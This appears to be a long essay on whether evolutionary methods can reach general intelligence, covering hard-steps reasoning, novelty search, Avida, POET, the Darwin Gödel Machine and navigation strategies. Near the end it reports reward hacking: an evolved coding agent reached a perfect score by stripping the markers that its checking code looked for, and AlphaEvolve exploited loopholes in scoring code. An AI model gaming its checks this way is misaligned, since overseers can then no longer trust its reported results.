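The fact that evolution produced us does not, on its own, show that there was a smooth path to human-level intelligence, because we could only have observed a history that led to us. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life get there. In the other, there is no such path, and only one planet with life in 10^1000 gets there, by luck. In both cases, every civilization that evolves will find that evolution produced its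 ancestors.

Philosophers disagree about this last point. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers, and since all observers come from planets where intelligence evolved, our existence doesn't favor either possibility. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favor hypotheses on which more observers like them exist, which multiplies the odds of easy evolution over hard evolution by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

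The same selection effect distorts the timing. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people try to pick five locks by trial and error. On average, the locks take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. Each person has one hour for all five, and we hear only about those who succeed. In one successful run, the times from shortest to longest are about 18 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 17 minutes and 19 minutes. The two short times probably belong to the two easy locks, but we can't tell from the other three which lock normally takes one hour and which takes 100. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take about a quarter of an hour in the successful runs, because anyone who spent much longer on it ran out of time.

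In the evolutionary version, a "hard step" is one that would take longer, on average, than a planet can support life. On the planets where intelligence evolves anyway, all the hard steps take roughly the same time on average, however hard each one is. So we can infer very little about how hard a step was from the time it took on Earth.

Timing does say something about how many hard steps there were. In the simplest model, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Suppose Earth can support life for 5.5 billion years and humans appeared with 1.1 billion years left. Among planets that succeed, the share that finish at least that early is:

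(4.4 ÷ 5.5)ⁿ = 0.8ⁿ

For seven hard steps, this probability is 21%, the figure Shulman and Bostrom quote from Hanson. For 20, it is about 1%. If the model is right, Earth's history probably contained a handful of hard steps rather than dozens.

The model also gives Brooks some support. In the model, the final hard step ends with the arrival of human-level intelligence, and the others fall at random across the preceding 4.4 billion years. If there were seven hard steps, the chance that any of the first six fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period very probably contained at most one hard step. The chance that only the final step fell within the 550 million years since the first vertebrates is about 45%.

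Most of the hard steps may well have come early. But the model includes only the number of steps, not their difficulty, and the one remaining step could be harder than all the others combined. In that case, an engineer who had built a machine as capable as a chimpanzee would still have most of the work left to do, even with only one step remaining.

### Abilities that evolved more than once

Abilities that evolved outside our own line of ancestry are better evidence, because our existence does not guarantee that we would find them. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours. Finding it on Earth then makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. This calculation doesn't work for an ability that our own evolution required, since we would find it either way.

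Memory passes this test. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, with memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, evolved similar abilities. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without practice.

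Navigation is just as widespread. Honeybees fly out to flowers and find their way back to the hive with brains of just under a million neurons. Insects descend from the same wormlike ancestor as octopuses and people, but honeybees' homing ability evolved largely separately from that of rats or pigeons.

Good navigation and good memory evolved many times, which suggests that neither is extremely hard to evolve for a creature that already has a nervous system. That is encouraging for anyone trying to evolve these abilities in simulation. But human-level intelligence evolved only once, and most animals that could find their way home never had descendants that could do much more. This undermines the claim that evolving navigation and memory is most of the difficulty in reaching human-level intelligence.

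The single case of human-level intelligence is weaker evidence than it looks that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because humans may have prevented a second case. They wiped out many species and became the dominant tool users. Any species that reached this level first might do the same, so most civilizations could be alone on their planets even if intelligence evolved easily.

Shulman and Bostrom also warn that similar behavior can come from different designs. An octopus may remember things in a way that evolution could never have extended to human-level thought. The shared ancestor may also have had an obscure feature that arose by extraordinary luck and made all the later nervous systems possible. Animals with very different eyes, for example, all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, inherited from a common ancestor.

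A design that works can block a better one. If the first nervous system to evolve takes over every available niche, a design with more room for improvement may never evolve. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could get stuck in the same way, although engineers can more easily abandon an approach and start again.

### The first step and the last

The worry about designs that cannot be extended is older than this evolutionary version. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012), a philosopher who criticized AI research from the 1960s onward, credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the "first step fallacy", which is to predict from limited early success that a project will eventually succeed. Dreyfus compares this to climbing a hill, where the climber does gain height but has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on, because the hill has a top.

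Dreyfus also makes the much stronger claim that there is no reason to think AI research is making progress toward its goal or that the goal is even possible. If it is impossible, he adds, talk of incremental progress makes no sense. That is true, but the fallacy doesn't show that the goal is impossible, only that early success cannot settle the question. Early success is still some evidence that a method will eventually work if methods that will work are more likely to achieve it than methods that won't.

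Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had answered Dreyfus's earlier articles decades before, in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). Dreyfus had described a pattern in AI of early success followed by unexpected difficulties, and had concluded that programs could not go far beyond what they could already do. Papert replied that Dreyfus kept treating the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. For example, Dreyfus assumed that a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry, and drew general conclusions from how long this would take.

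Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if a task was beyond the machines of the 1950s, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage it. Dreyfus treated whether computers could play chess as a yes-or-no question, although some could already play to some degree, and one had beaten him while his paper was in press.

When critics charged that AI had stagnated, Papert asked how anyone was measuring progress. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole airplanes, but no engineer working on supersonic airliners in the 1960s could have built an airplane alone. An outsider who counted only finished airplanes would have thought that aviation had slowed down just as it was maturing.

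Papert was right that a failure does not prove a goal impossible, which is compatible with Bar-Hillel's warning that a success does not prove it reachable. Later history includes examples of both. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40, but the early chess programs did lead there, largely through faster machines and deeper search, as Papert's point about capacity would suggest. But in machine translation, Bar-Hillel's own field, programs built on hand-written rules never became good enough, and the ones that eventually did learned from huge numbers of examples.

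Language models are the most striking example of a first step that scaled. Early ones produced a few plausible sentences, and larger models trained on more text with much the same objective learned to write software and solve mathematical problems. Their success shows that a modest start can lead to much greater abilities. But such starts are easy to pick out afterward. Most people have forgotten the methods that looked just as promising and then stalled, so, as in the lock-picking problem, we mostly hear about the attempts that worked.

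A long run of successes on harder and harder tasks is better evidence than one early success, because a method that is going to stall has had more chances to do so. But it still matters whether the tasks lead toward general intelligence. Chess programs progressed from beginner to champion, yet Shulman and Bostrom note that the methods used in these programs do not adapt easily to other kinds of thinking. Similarly, a robot that progressed from small mazes to enormous ones would show only that its method scales in mazes.

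### A common order of development

Even if the steps are not equally hard, they might come in a predictable order. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that machines may gain abilities in a common order, perhaps the same one as crows, people and other animals, at least until they approach general intelligence. He noted that language models seem to learn syntax before semantics. Agents that move around in a space and have some memory might develop object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight, at a predictable point. If so, researchers could estimate how far away general intelligence is by checking how far a machine has progressed through the sequence.

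The best-known sequence of this kind comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how infants develop. Jacobs et al. (2019) explain that Piaget cared about the order and structure of the stages and treated the age at which a child reached each one only as an indicator. An infant starts with reflexes, then repeats movements of its own body, such as sucking its thumb, and then repeats actions on objects, such as shaking a toy to make a noise. In the fourth stage, it combines such actions to reach a goal.

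Object permanence develops in six stages in humans. *Object permanence in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)* reports that apes, other mammals and several kinds of bird reach some or all of these stages. Bird species differ most at the sixth, when an animal must follow an object through moves it cannot see. If an experimenter hides a nut in a cup, takes the cup behind a screen and brings it back empty, an animal at this stage will look behind the screen. Crows and their relatives can develop as far as apes do, and faster, although birds have no layered cortex like that of mammals.

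This is good evidence that very different brains can develop one ability in a similar order, but part of that order may be unavoidable. An animal can hardly work out where a hidden nut has gone if it doesn't know that it still exists, so any learner, including a machine, would have to master these stages in sequence. It doesn't follow that unrelated abilities, such as navigation and arithmetic, also develop in a fixed order.

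In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for a common order in which language models learn tasks. They took nine models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and tested about 20 copies of each, saved at different points in early training. The tests were 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 tasks that chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". For each model, they recorded when its accuracy on each task first passed a fixed level, then compared the resulting orders across models.

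The models learned the tasks in very similar orders. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, extracting facts from a passage, logic, simple knowledge of the world and arithmetic with several steps. The models usually learned combined tasks after their parts. Liu and colleagues could predict much of a combined task's learning curve from the curves of tasks that the model represented internally in a similar way.

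However, the agreement disappeared when they counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score on it, rather than a fixed level. Under this definition, a model that never gets more than 20% of arithmetic problems right could "learn" arithmetic early. The fixed level seems more sensible, but it partly ranks the tasks by difficulty, since models reach any fixed level sooner on easy tasks. The agreement may therefore mean only that the same tasks are easy for all of these models, which were all trained to predict text.

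Turner came to doubt that a common order would be much use for forecasting. In a discussion of Barnett's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), he shared his suggestion of such an order, with a later note saying he now thought it depended heavily on the kind of data a system learned from. He believed that GPT-4 had no spatial awareness despite its other abilities, and that progress was coming from language models instead of agents trained in simulated 3D worlds. Two years later, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025) still answered "Not yet" to the question in their title, *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*

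This doubt seems right. A fixed order among word tasks helps someone training a language model check whether the run is on schedule. But a forecaster who expected machines to match a crow's spatial skill before doing advanced mathematics would have been very surprised.

### Theorems before housework

Moravec observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. The gap has since become much wider as AI improved at intellectual tasks. By November 2026 AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while robots were still worse than people at ordinary housework.

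Robots have improved a lot. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers through several cities without a driver. In 1967 Dreyfus doubted that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough for ping-pong, and in 2024 Google DeepMind reported a robot arm that won 13 of its 29 matches against human players. Unfamiliar homes are harder for robots. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms that they had not seen in training, though they still made mistakes. That October the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, and planned to have remote human operators guide it through chores it had not yet learned.

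Moravec explained the paradox by evolutionary age. He argued that seeing and walking feel effortless because evolution has had so long to perfect them, whereas abstract thought is so recent that people are not very good at it, so machines have less to match. If so, older abilities should be harder to reproduce in machines than newer ones, but the record is mixed. By 2015, image classifiers made fewer errors than a trained person on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Programs could not hold a good conversation until years later, although vision is hundreds of millions of years older than language.

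The supply of training data explains this better. The internet contained vast numbers of labeled photographs and an enormous amount of text, but no comparable record of what hands feel and do while loading a dishwasher. The speed of feedback also matters. A program can check a formal proof automatically and try again at once, while a robot's bad grip shows only when it drops a real plate. Jakobi's corridor controllers evolved far faster in simulation than they could have on a real robot. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that evolving physical robots in real time might take millions of years to repeat the important developments in intelligence.

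Robots' slow progress at housework fits the claim that sensing and moving are harder to engineer than Brooks's critics assumed, but it doesn't support the claim that these abilities have to come first. Language models reached research-level mathematics without first learning to find food or move around a room.

Sutton or LeCun could reply that the models inherited some of the results of evolution's early steps without repeating them, because they learned from text written by people who could see, move and remember. This reply is plausible, and it would preserve the idea that reasoning originally depended on older skills. But anyone who makes it concedes that an engineer who can use those results does not have to build a machine with a squirrel's abilities first.

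The reply matters more for agents that start with no human writing to learn from, such as a population evolving in a simulated maze. If the population's abilities have to build on one another, the experimenter must find a way to produce the early ones by selection alone.

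## Can rewarding each step lead evolution to general intelligence?

Selection can favor one agent over another only if their scores differ. Clune gives an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two researchers in evolutionary computation. Suppose a breeder tries to get human-level intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests and letting the best scorers reproduce. Every bacterium scores zero, so the breeder has no basis for choosing. The test becomes useful only when the organisms taking it are about as intelligent as a child, and selection by IQ test could not have produced such organisms.

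An obvious way to give evolution a signal before general intelligence appears is to reward simpler achievements, such as moving, finding food or getting through a maze. Jakobi did this on a small scale by giving his corridor robots points for the distance they covered. But such rewards can be deceptive, meaning that the score rises while evolution moves away from the goal. Clune considers this worse than having no signal, which leaves evolution to drift. Under a deceptive score, evolution settles on a mediocre solution and strong selection keeps it there.

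*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares deception to a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the tube, and escaping requires first pushing them together. A score based on how far apart the fingers were would penalize that necessary first step.

### Breeding from the robot nearest the goal

Lehman and Stanley tested this idea with a simulated robot in a walled maze. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest walls, and four others gave the goal's rough direction. A small neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT, a method that starts with very simple networks and adds neurons and connections over generations.

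In one version of the experiment, a robot's fitness depended on where it was when time ran out:

fitness = b − (distance from the robot to the goal)

The constant b keeps the score positive. The formula measures distance to the goal in a straight line, ignoring walls. Suppose b is 300. Robot A ends up in a dead end 10 units from the goal, with a wall in between. Robot B is 60 units from the goal but has just entered the corridor that leads there. A scores 290 and B scores 240, so A gets more offspring.

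Robot A's offspring will mostly behave like A and end up in or near the same dead end. To do better, one of them would have to turn back and travel a long way through places that score worse. A slight change to robot B might carry it around the next corner. The fitness score measures where a robot is now, not where its descendants could get to, so in this maze it ranks A above B even though B is the better robot to breed from.

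The alternative that Lehman and Stanley proposed, novelty search, rewards a robot for ending up where few robots have ended up before. They calculated a robot's novelty as:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] ÷ k

- x is the robot's behavior, which in this experiment is simply its final position.
- μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviors in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots that were novel in their day.
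- dist is the difference between two behaviors, here the squared distance between the two final positions.

Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, with its nearest neighbors 1, 2 and 2 units away, has a novelty of (1 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3 = 3. One that stops 10, 11 and 12 units from its nearest neighbors scores about 122, even if it is farther from the goal. Once the dead end has filled up, robots that stop there score almost nothing, and the archive keeps a record that the search has already reached it.

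Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times in each of two mazes. Each run had up to 250,000 evaluations, where an evaluation is one robot's timed attempt. As a check, they also ran evolution with random scores.

| What selection rewarded | Medium maze: runs solved | Average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Average evaluations in solved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
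| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

Closeness to the goal was a useful but slow guide in the medium maze and no better than chance in the hard one. The robots, the networks and NEAT were the same in every row, so the score caused the failure. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret later repeated the maze result with a different evolutionary algorithm. Selecting for novelty alone found solutions fastest, while selecting for both novelty and fitness found more exact ones.

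Novelty search also did better outside mazes. When used to evolve a simulated two-legged robot, it produced walkers that covered 4.04 meters on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 meters for selection by distance. Early in evolution, a robot that swings its legs back and forth, as walking requires, usually falls over at once, so selection by distance discards it in favor of one that lands farther from the start when it falls.

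### Cheap novelty

Novelty search ignores the goal when it chooses parents, but the experimenters had the goal in mind when they described each robot by its final position, which they knew mattered in a maze. When they instead described each robot by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots in opposite corners could be equally far from the goal, so the program treated them as the same and lost useful starting points.

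Novelty search can work even when the number of possible behaviors is astronomically large. Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times during its run, describing its behavior with 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. They attribute this to NEAT trying simple networks first, since these mostly do orderly things, such as following a wall.

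Novelty search did fail in most runs after a small change to the maze. When two of the outer walls were removed, so that robots could wander off into empty space, it solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting robots by how close they got to the goal worked in 2 of 100, which is not significantly different. Robots in the closed maze soon had to learn to get around walls to reach anywhere new, but once it was open, they could keep being rewarded for leaving in slightly different directions.

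Novelty search is limited by how much novelty an agent can get without learning anything. This is a serious problem for reaching general intelligence, because a world rich enough to require intelligence probably also offers endless ways to behave differently without it. An agent that can write, for example, could produce a new string of nonsense every day. Lehman and Stanley don't claim that novelty search is better in general. They say it may not work for sorting patterns into categories, because neither walls nor physics limits the possible answers.

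### Steps that are within reach

If the IQ test fails because bacteria are so far from passing it, the breeder could start with an easier test. Researchers call this incremental evolution. In 1997 Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen used it to evolve agents that chase prey. They began with prey that stood still and made it faster as the agents improved. These agents hunted more efficiently and coped with more situations than agents that had faced fast prey from the start.

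The best evidence that intermediate rewards can matter comes from programs that perform logic functions on strings of bits. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing time. Programs earned extra time by performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logical operation built into the programs' language was NAND, and EQU requires at least five NAND operations.

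EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned a reward, but in none of 50 when only EQU earned one. The programs, the errors and the goal were the same, so the difference must have come from the rewards for simpler functions.

Lenski and colleagues could also see why those rewards helped. In the population they studied most closely, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. It needed 35 of them for EQU, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. Most of the code for EQU had already evolved for other purposes, and a single mutation completed it.

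In 36 other versions of the experiment, the experimenters withdrew the reward for one or two simpler functions, and 124 of 360 populations (34%) still evolved EQU. No single step was essential, which suggests that a rough set of milestone tasks can be enough.

But one essential step sharply reduced fitness. In the same population, the mutation just before EQU destroyed the ability to perform NAND, one of the easiest functions, and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, it lost that ability. Only two programs had the less fit genotype, and one of them founded the line that went on to perform EQU. Avida lets weaker programs reproduce, though less often, whereas selecting only the top scorers would have eliminated that ancestor.

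Lenski and colleagues knew which steps to reward because they knew how EQU is built from simpler logic operations. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for general intelligence. Soltoggio and colleagues note that it is still unclear which stepping stones on the way to intelligent life were hardest for natural evolution, and that evolving intelligent software has proved harder than its pioneers hoped. Learning to solve mazes could be one of the steps, or it could look like progress but only make a population very good at mazes, without leading to other abilities.

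Clune adds examples from the history of technology. Someone who wanted a microwave oven and paid engineers to heat food ever faster would not have funded radar, which led to the microwave. Such examples are easy to pick after the fact, and there are counterexamples. Chess programs reached world-champion level largely by getting better at chess. Clune accepts that aiming at a chosen task can work when the learner already has most of the skill it needs, but he objects to aiming directly at something as distant as general intelligence.

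### An algorithm that sets its own problems

Clune proposes instead to build an AI-generating algorithm, a program that starts simple and produces general AI by itself. It would need to do three things that researchers now do largely by hand:

- design the layout of the agents' neural networks
- improve the way the agents learn, so that they pick up each new task faster
- create the environments in which they learn, in a useful order

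Clune thinks generating the environments in which agents learn is the hardest part, and in 2019 researchers had studied it least. He argues that having agents compete against each other is not enough because the game itself never changes, so agents that only play virtual soccer will never learn to write poetry. He wants an open-ended algorithm that keeps inventing new problems and solving them, as evolution did when trees created a niche for vines and gazelles created one for cheetahs. He expects general AI to emerge eventually as the solution to one or more of these problems.

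This approach does not require anyone to define or measure general intelligence, because, as Clune puts it, "we will know it when we see it". This helps guide the search, because a search with no intelligence score cannot get stuck maximizing a bad one. Gregor and Besse (2021), in *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter*, give another reason to avoid explicit objectives. Even a reward for reproduction, which seems the most natural one, could backfire. A predator might kill its offspring to improve its chances of having more and collecting the reward again.

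The claim is much weaker as a way of recognizing success. Researchers who looked closely at GPT-6 Astra in 2026 could not agree on whether it had general intelligence, even though it answered questions in English. An evolved agent from an alien simulated world would be harder to judge.

Clune also argues that this approach is the only one certain to be possible, because evolution on Earth has already produced general intelligence. That proves it can happen but, given the selection effect described in the previous section, not that it is likely. Clune acknowledges that natural evolution used an enormous amount of computation, and his proposal depends on finding a shortcut that doesn't need a planet-sized computer.

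### POET, step by step

In an early experiment of this kind, Jonathan Brant and Stanley evolved mazes and maze-solving robots together. A robot could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one robot solved it. The mazes grew more complex, and the robots continued to solve them. Gregor and Besse object that the process resembles a random walk through solvable mazes, because once a robot can solve a maze, it is under no pressure to improve.

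Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, added that push. Clune and Stanley jointly led the work. POET evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and pairs each course with a neural network that controls a walker on it. It starts with flat ground and a network with random connections, then repeats these steps:

1. Copy some of the courses on which the walker already scores at least 200, and change the copies at random. A change might widen the gaps, raise the stumps or roughen the ground.
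2. Discard any new course that is too hard or too easy, meaning that the walker tried on it scores below 50 or above 300. Favor the courses least like earlier ones. When there are too many, retire the oldest.
3. Train each walker on its own course. The program tries 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts its connection weights toward those that did better.
4. Every so often, test the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

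A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when a walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the detours were necessary by training new walkers directly on courses that POET had solved, using the same training method. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because a walker that falls loses 100 points and standing still carries no penalty. Maximizing the score had therefore led them into a dead end much like the one in the maze.

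The POET experiments also tested incremental evolution. New walkers began on flat ground, and the obstacles grew step by step until they matched the target course, using as much computation as POET had. This often worked for the easiest target courses but failed on the harder ones. Most people would design milestones this way, as a single sequence leading straight to the goal, but that was not enough to solve the harder courses.

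When Wang and colleagues stopped POET from moving walkers between courses, it solved none of the most difficult class of courses. With transfers allowed, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts in each run to replace a course's walker with one from another course brought in a better walker. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. Its copy, sent to a course with small stumps, kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349 after further training, while the crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount. Training on the harder course had improved performance on the easier one, a benefit that a designer arranging courses from easy to hard would not have planned for.

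All these comparisons used courses that POET had created and solved. They show that POET can solve courses that direct training cannot, but not that it would solve a course someone else had chosen. Wang and colleagues say that it cannot guarantee this. That is a large gap for Clune's purposes, because human-level general intelligence is a goal that people have chosen, however vaguely.

POET also relies on objectives more than its description suggests. It doesn't aim at any particular course, but on every course a hand-written score rewards moving forward. Only the choice of courses is open-ended, and they all come from one small family.

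### How would anyone know it was progress?

Progress in a run without a goal can't be measured by how close the run is to reaching one. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, acknowledge that a skeptic might see such a run as wandering almost at random. They answer that the walkers learned to cross jagged ground and to brace for a landing after a long fall, and that no other method they know of teaches such skills from scratch. This is a fair answer for walking, since anyone can recognize a good walker, but it helps less with general intelligence, where the early steps may look nothing like the goal, just as bacteria on the early Earth would have given an observer no reason to expect human intelligence.

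Researchers have proposed several measures that do not require a goal.

**Diversity** is the range of different things a run has produced, but it is difficult to decide what counts as different. Wang and colleagues compare two courses by how they rank the same walkers. Suppose walkers A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground. Their ranks, rescaled from 0.5 for the best to −0.5 for the worst, are (0.5, 0, −0.5). On a course with high stumps, C wins because it walks with one leg raised, and the ranks are (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between the two courses is √(1 + 0 + 1), or about 1.4. A third course that looks strange but ranks the walkers as flat ground does is at distance zero from flat ground, so it adds no diversity. This measure works in any domain because it uses only the ranks, not features such as stumps or gaps.

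Complexity is easy to measure, for instance by counting a network's connections, but a more complex network is not necessarily better. In the medium maze, networks evolved by rewarding closeness to the goal had 67 connections on average, while those evolved by novelty search had 25. The larger networks took three times as long to find and solved the same maze. Lehman and Stanley also point out that novelty search could forever produce more complex robots that merely stop at slightly different points in the maze, which would be of no interest to anyone.

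**Evolvability** is the capacity to produce useful variation. Because it concerns an agent's descendants, it comes closest to what the fitness score was missing in the maze. But different ways of measuring it give conflicting results. Clune reports that networks from novelty search were more compact and produced more varied behavior when randomly altered, which suggests higher evolvability. Yet when he and his colleagues gave such networks new tasks, the networks did not adapt any faster.

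**Continued adaptation** is the oldest of these ideas. In the 1990s Mark Bedau and colleagues devised a test of whether new traits keep appearing and persist longer than they would by chance. Tierra, an early world of self-copying programs, evolved parasites and then resistance to them, but Gregor and Besse note that its evolution eventually petered out. A later simulated world called Geb passed Bedau's test, yet Lehman and Stanley say it did not seem to reach anything like the diversity or complexity of nature. So either the test is too easy or it measures something other than what people wanted.

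Wang and colleagues introduced a measure called the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, or ANNECS. A new course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for every walker the run has produced so far, and if some walker later solves it. These conditions exclude trivial and impossible courses. In the original POET, the count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds because the program could vary only a few kinds of obstacle. The enhanced version drew its landscapes with evolving neural networks and was still adding courses at 60,000 rounds, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues expect that count to level off too, once the program runs out of new courses that a walker could physically cross.

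ANNECS is useful because it can show that a run has stalled, but a rising count doesn't show that any agent is becoming more general. Wang and colleagues found that their walkers tended to specialize in particular courses, so the count can rise by one each time a new specialist solves a new course, and a large set of specialists would score very well. A rising count also establishes only that the new environments are novel, not that they are interesting, though *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) treats it as a sign of both.

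None of these measures can show whether general intelligence is getting closer. An experimenter would have to test for that separately, by taking agents out of the run from time to time and giving them unfamiliar tasks, without letting the results affect which agents reproduce. These tests would still miss an agent that does badly now but whose descendants will do well, and they would run into the bacteria problem again if every agent scored zero.

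### When a benchmark is the fitness function

Researchers can also evolve programs by using a language model instead of random mutation, as Lehman, Stanley and colleagues did in 2022. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a person supplies a starting program and code that scores it. Language models generate changes, and the system runs and scores each new version and keeps a varied set of good ones to build on. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

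The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues introduced the same month, applies the idea to coding agents. Each agent edits its own code to produce a child, and the child's fitness is its score on a benchmark of programming problems. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%.

The missing signal is hardly a problem for these systems. Unlike the breeder in Stanley and Lehman's example, who starts with bacteria, they start with a language model that can already program. The first agent therefore solved a fifth of the problems, and benchmark scores could be used immediately to distinguish better children from worse ones.

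Deception does occur, but it is milder than in the hard maze. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of old agents and sometimes extends one that scored poorly. The line that led to its best agent included versions that scored worse than their parents, and when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always extended the latest agent, the gains were much smaller. The Huxley-Gödel Machine results in the first section also suggest that a benchmark score is a weak guide to which agent to extend, though a better one than distance was in the hard maze, where selecting by distance did no better than selecting at random.

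These systems also find ways to raise the score without doing the task. Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve an agent that would stop claiming to have run tests it had not run, but one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking code looked for. The mathematician Terence Tao and several colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and Tao reported that it was very good at finding loopholes in carelessly written scoring code. This problem differs from deception because better checking code can close a loophole, while measuring the distance more carefully would not have helped the maze robot, which really was near the goal when it was in the dead end.

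In the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs, the language model's weights stayed fixed. Evolution changed the code around the model, such as its tools for editing files and its way of comparing several attempted solutions. The rise from 20% to 50% therefore came from improving that code, and most of the intelligence involved had come from training on human text before evolution began. Clune's algorithm, by contrast, starts from almost nothing, so these runs don't show whether selection alone could have produced the model.

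## What does success at navigation show?

An agent can reach a goal by several strategies, some of which need much less intelligence than others. Experimenters can't tell from success alone which strategy the agent used, so they change the maze and watch what the agent does next.

### Five ways through one maze

The main strategies are:

- Memorized turns: repeating a fixed series of movements
- Wall-following: keeping a wall on the same side all the way
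- Gradient-following: moving whichever way a signal, such as a smell or a light, gets stronger
- Path integration: adding up one's own movements to keep track of the distance and direction to a known point
- Internal map: storing how places lie in relation to one another, and planning routes from that

Suppose a corridor runs 2 m north from the start to a junction. The right-hand branch goes 4 m east and then 2 m south to food. The left-hand branch leads to the same food by a 22 m loop. The food is therefore 4 m due east of the start, behind a solid wall. Its smell drifts along the corridors.

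Five agents that navigate in different ways all reach the food by the same 8 m route. An agent with memorized turns goes forward, right and right again, and so does one that keeps the wall on its right. An agent that follows smell turns right at the junction, where the smell is stronger because that branch is shorter. A path integrator that has visited the food before knows that it lies 4 m east of the start. At the junction, 2 m north of the start, it calculates that the food is 4 m east and 2 m south, so it goes east. An agent with a map compares the two branches and takes the shorter one.

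The table shows what happens when the experimenter makes one change at a time.

| Strategy | Agent carried to the left-hand branch, 2 m from the junction and facing it | Barrier in the right-hand branch | New door leading straight from the start to the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized turns | Fails: turns into the old start corridor | Fails at the barrier | Ignores the door |
| Wall-following | Succeeds after a detour | Succeeds by the loop | Takes it, because it is on the right |
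| Gradient-following | Succeeds | Succeeds, as the smell now comes around the loop | Takes it |
| Path integration | Fails: looks for food in the right-hand branch, 2 m past the junction | Knows the direction but not the way around | Takes it |
| Internal map | Succeeds once it recognizes where it is | Takes the loop, if the map includes it | Takes it, if the map records distances and directions |

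Four of the five strategies use the new door, so taking a shortcut is weak evidence of a map. For a better test, the experimenter could remove the food and its smell, carry the agent to a different starting point, and open several new doors, only one of which leads to where the food used to be.

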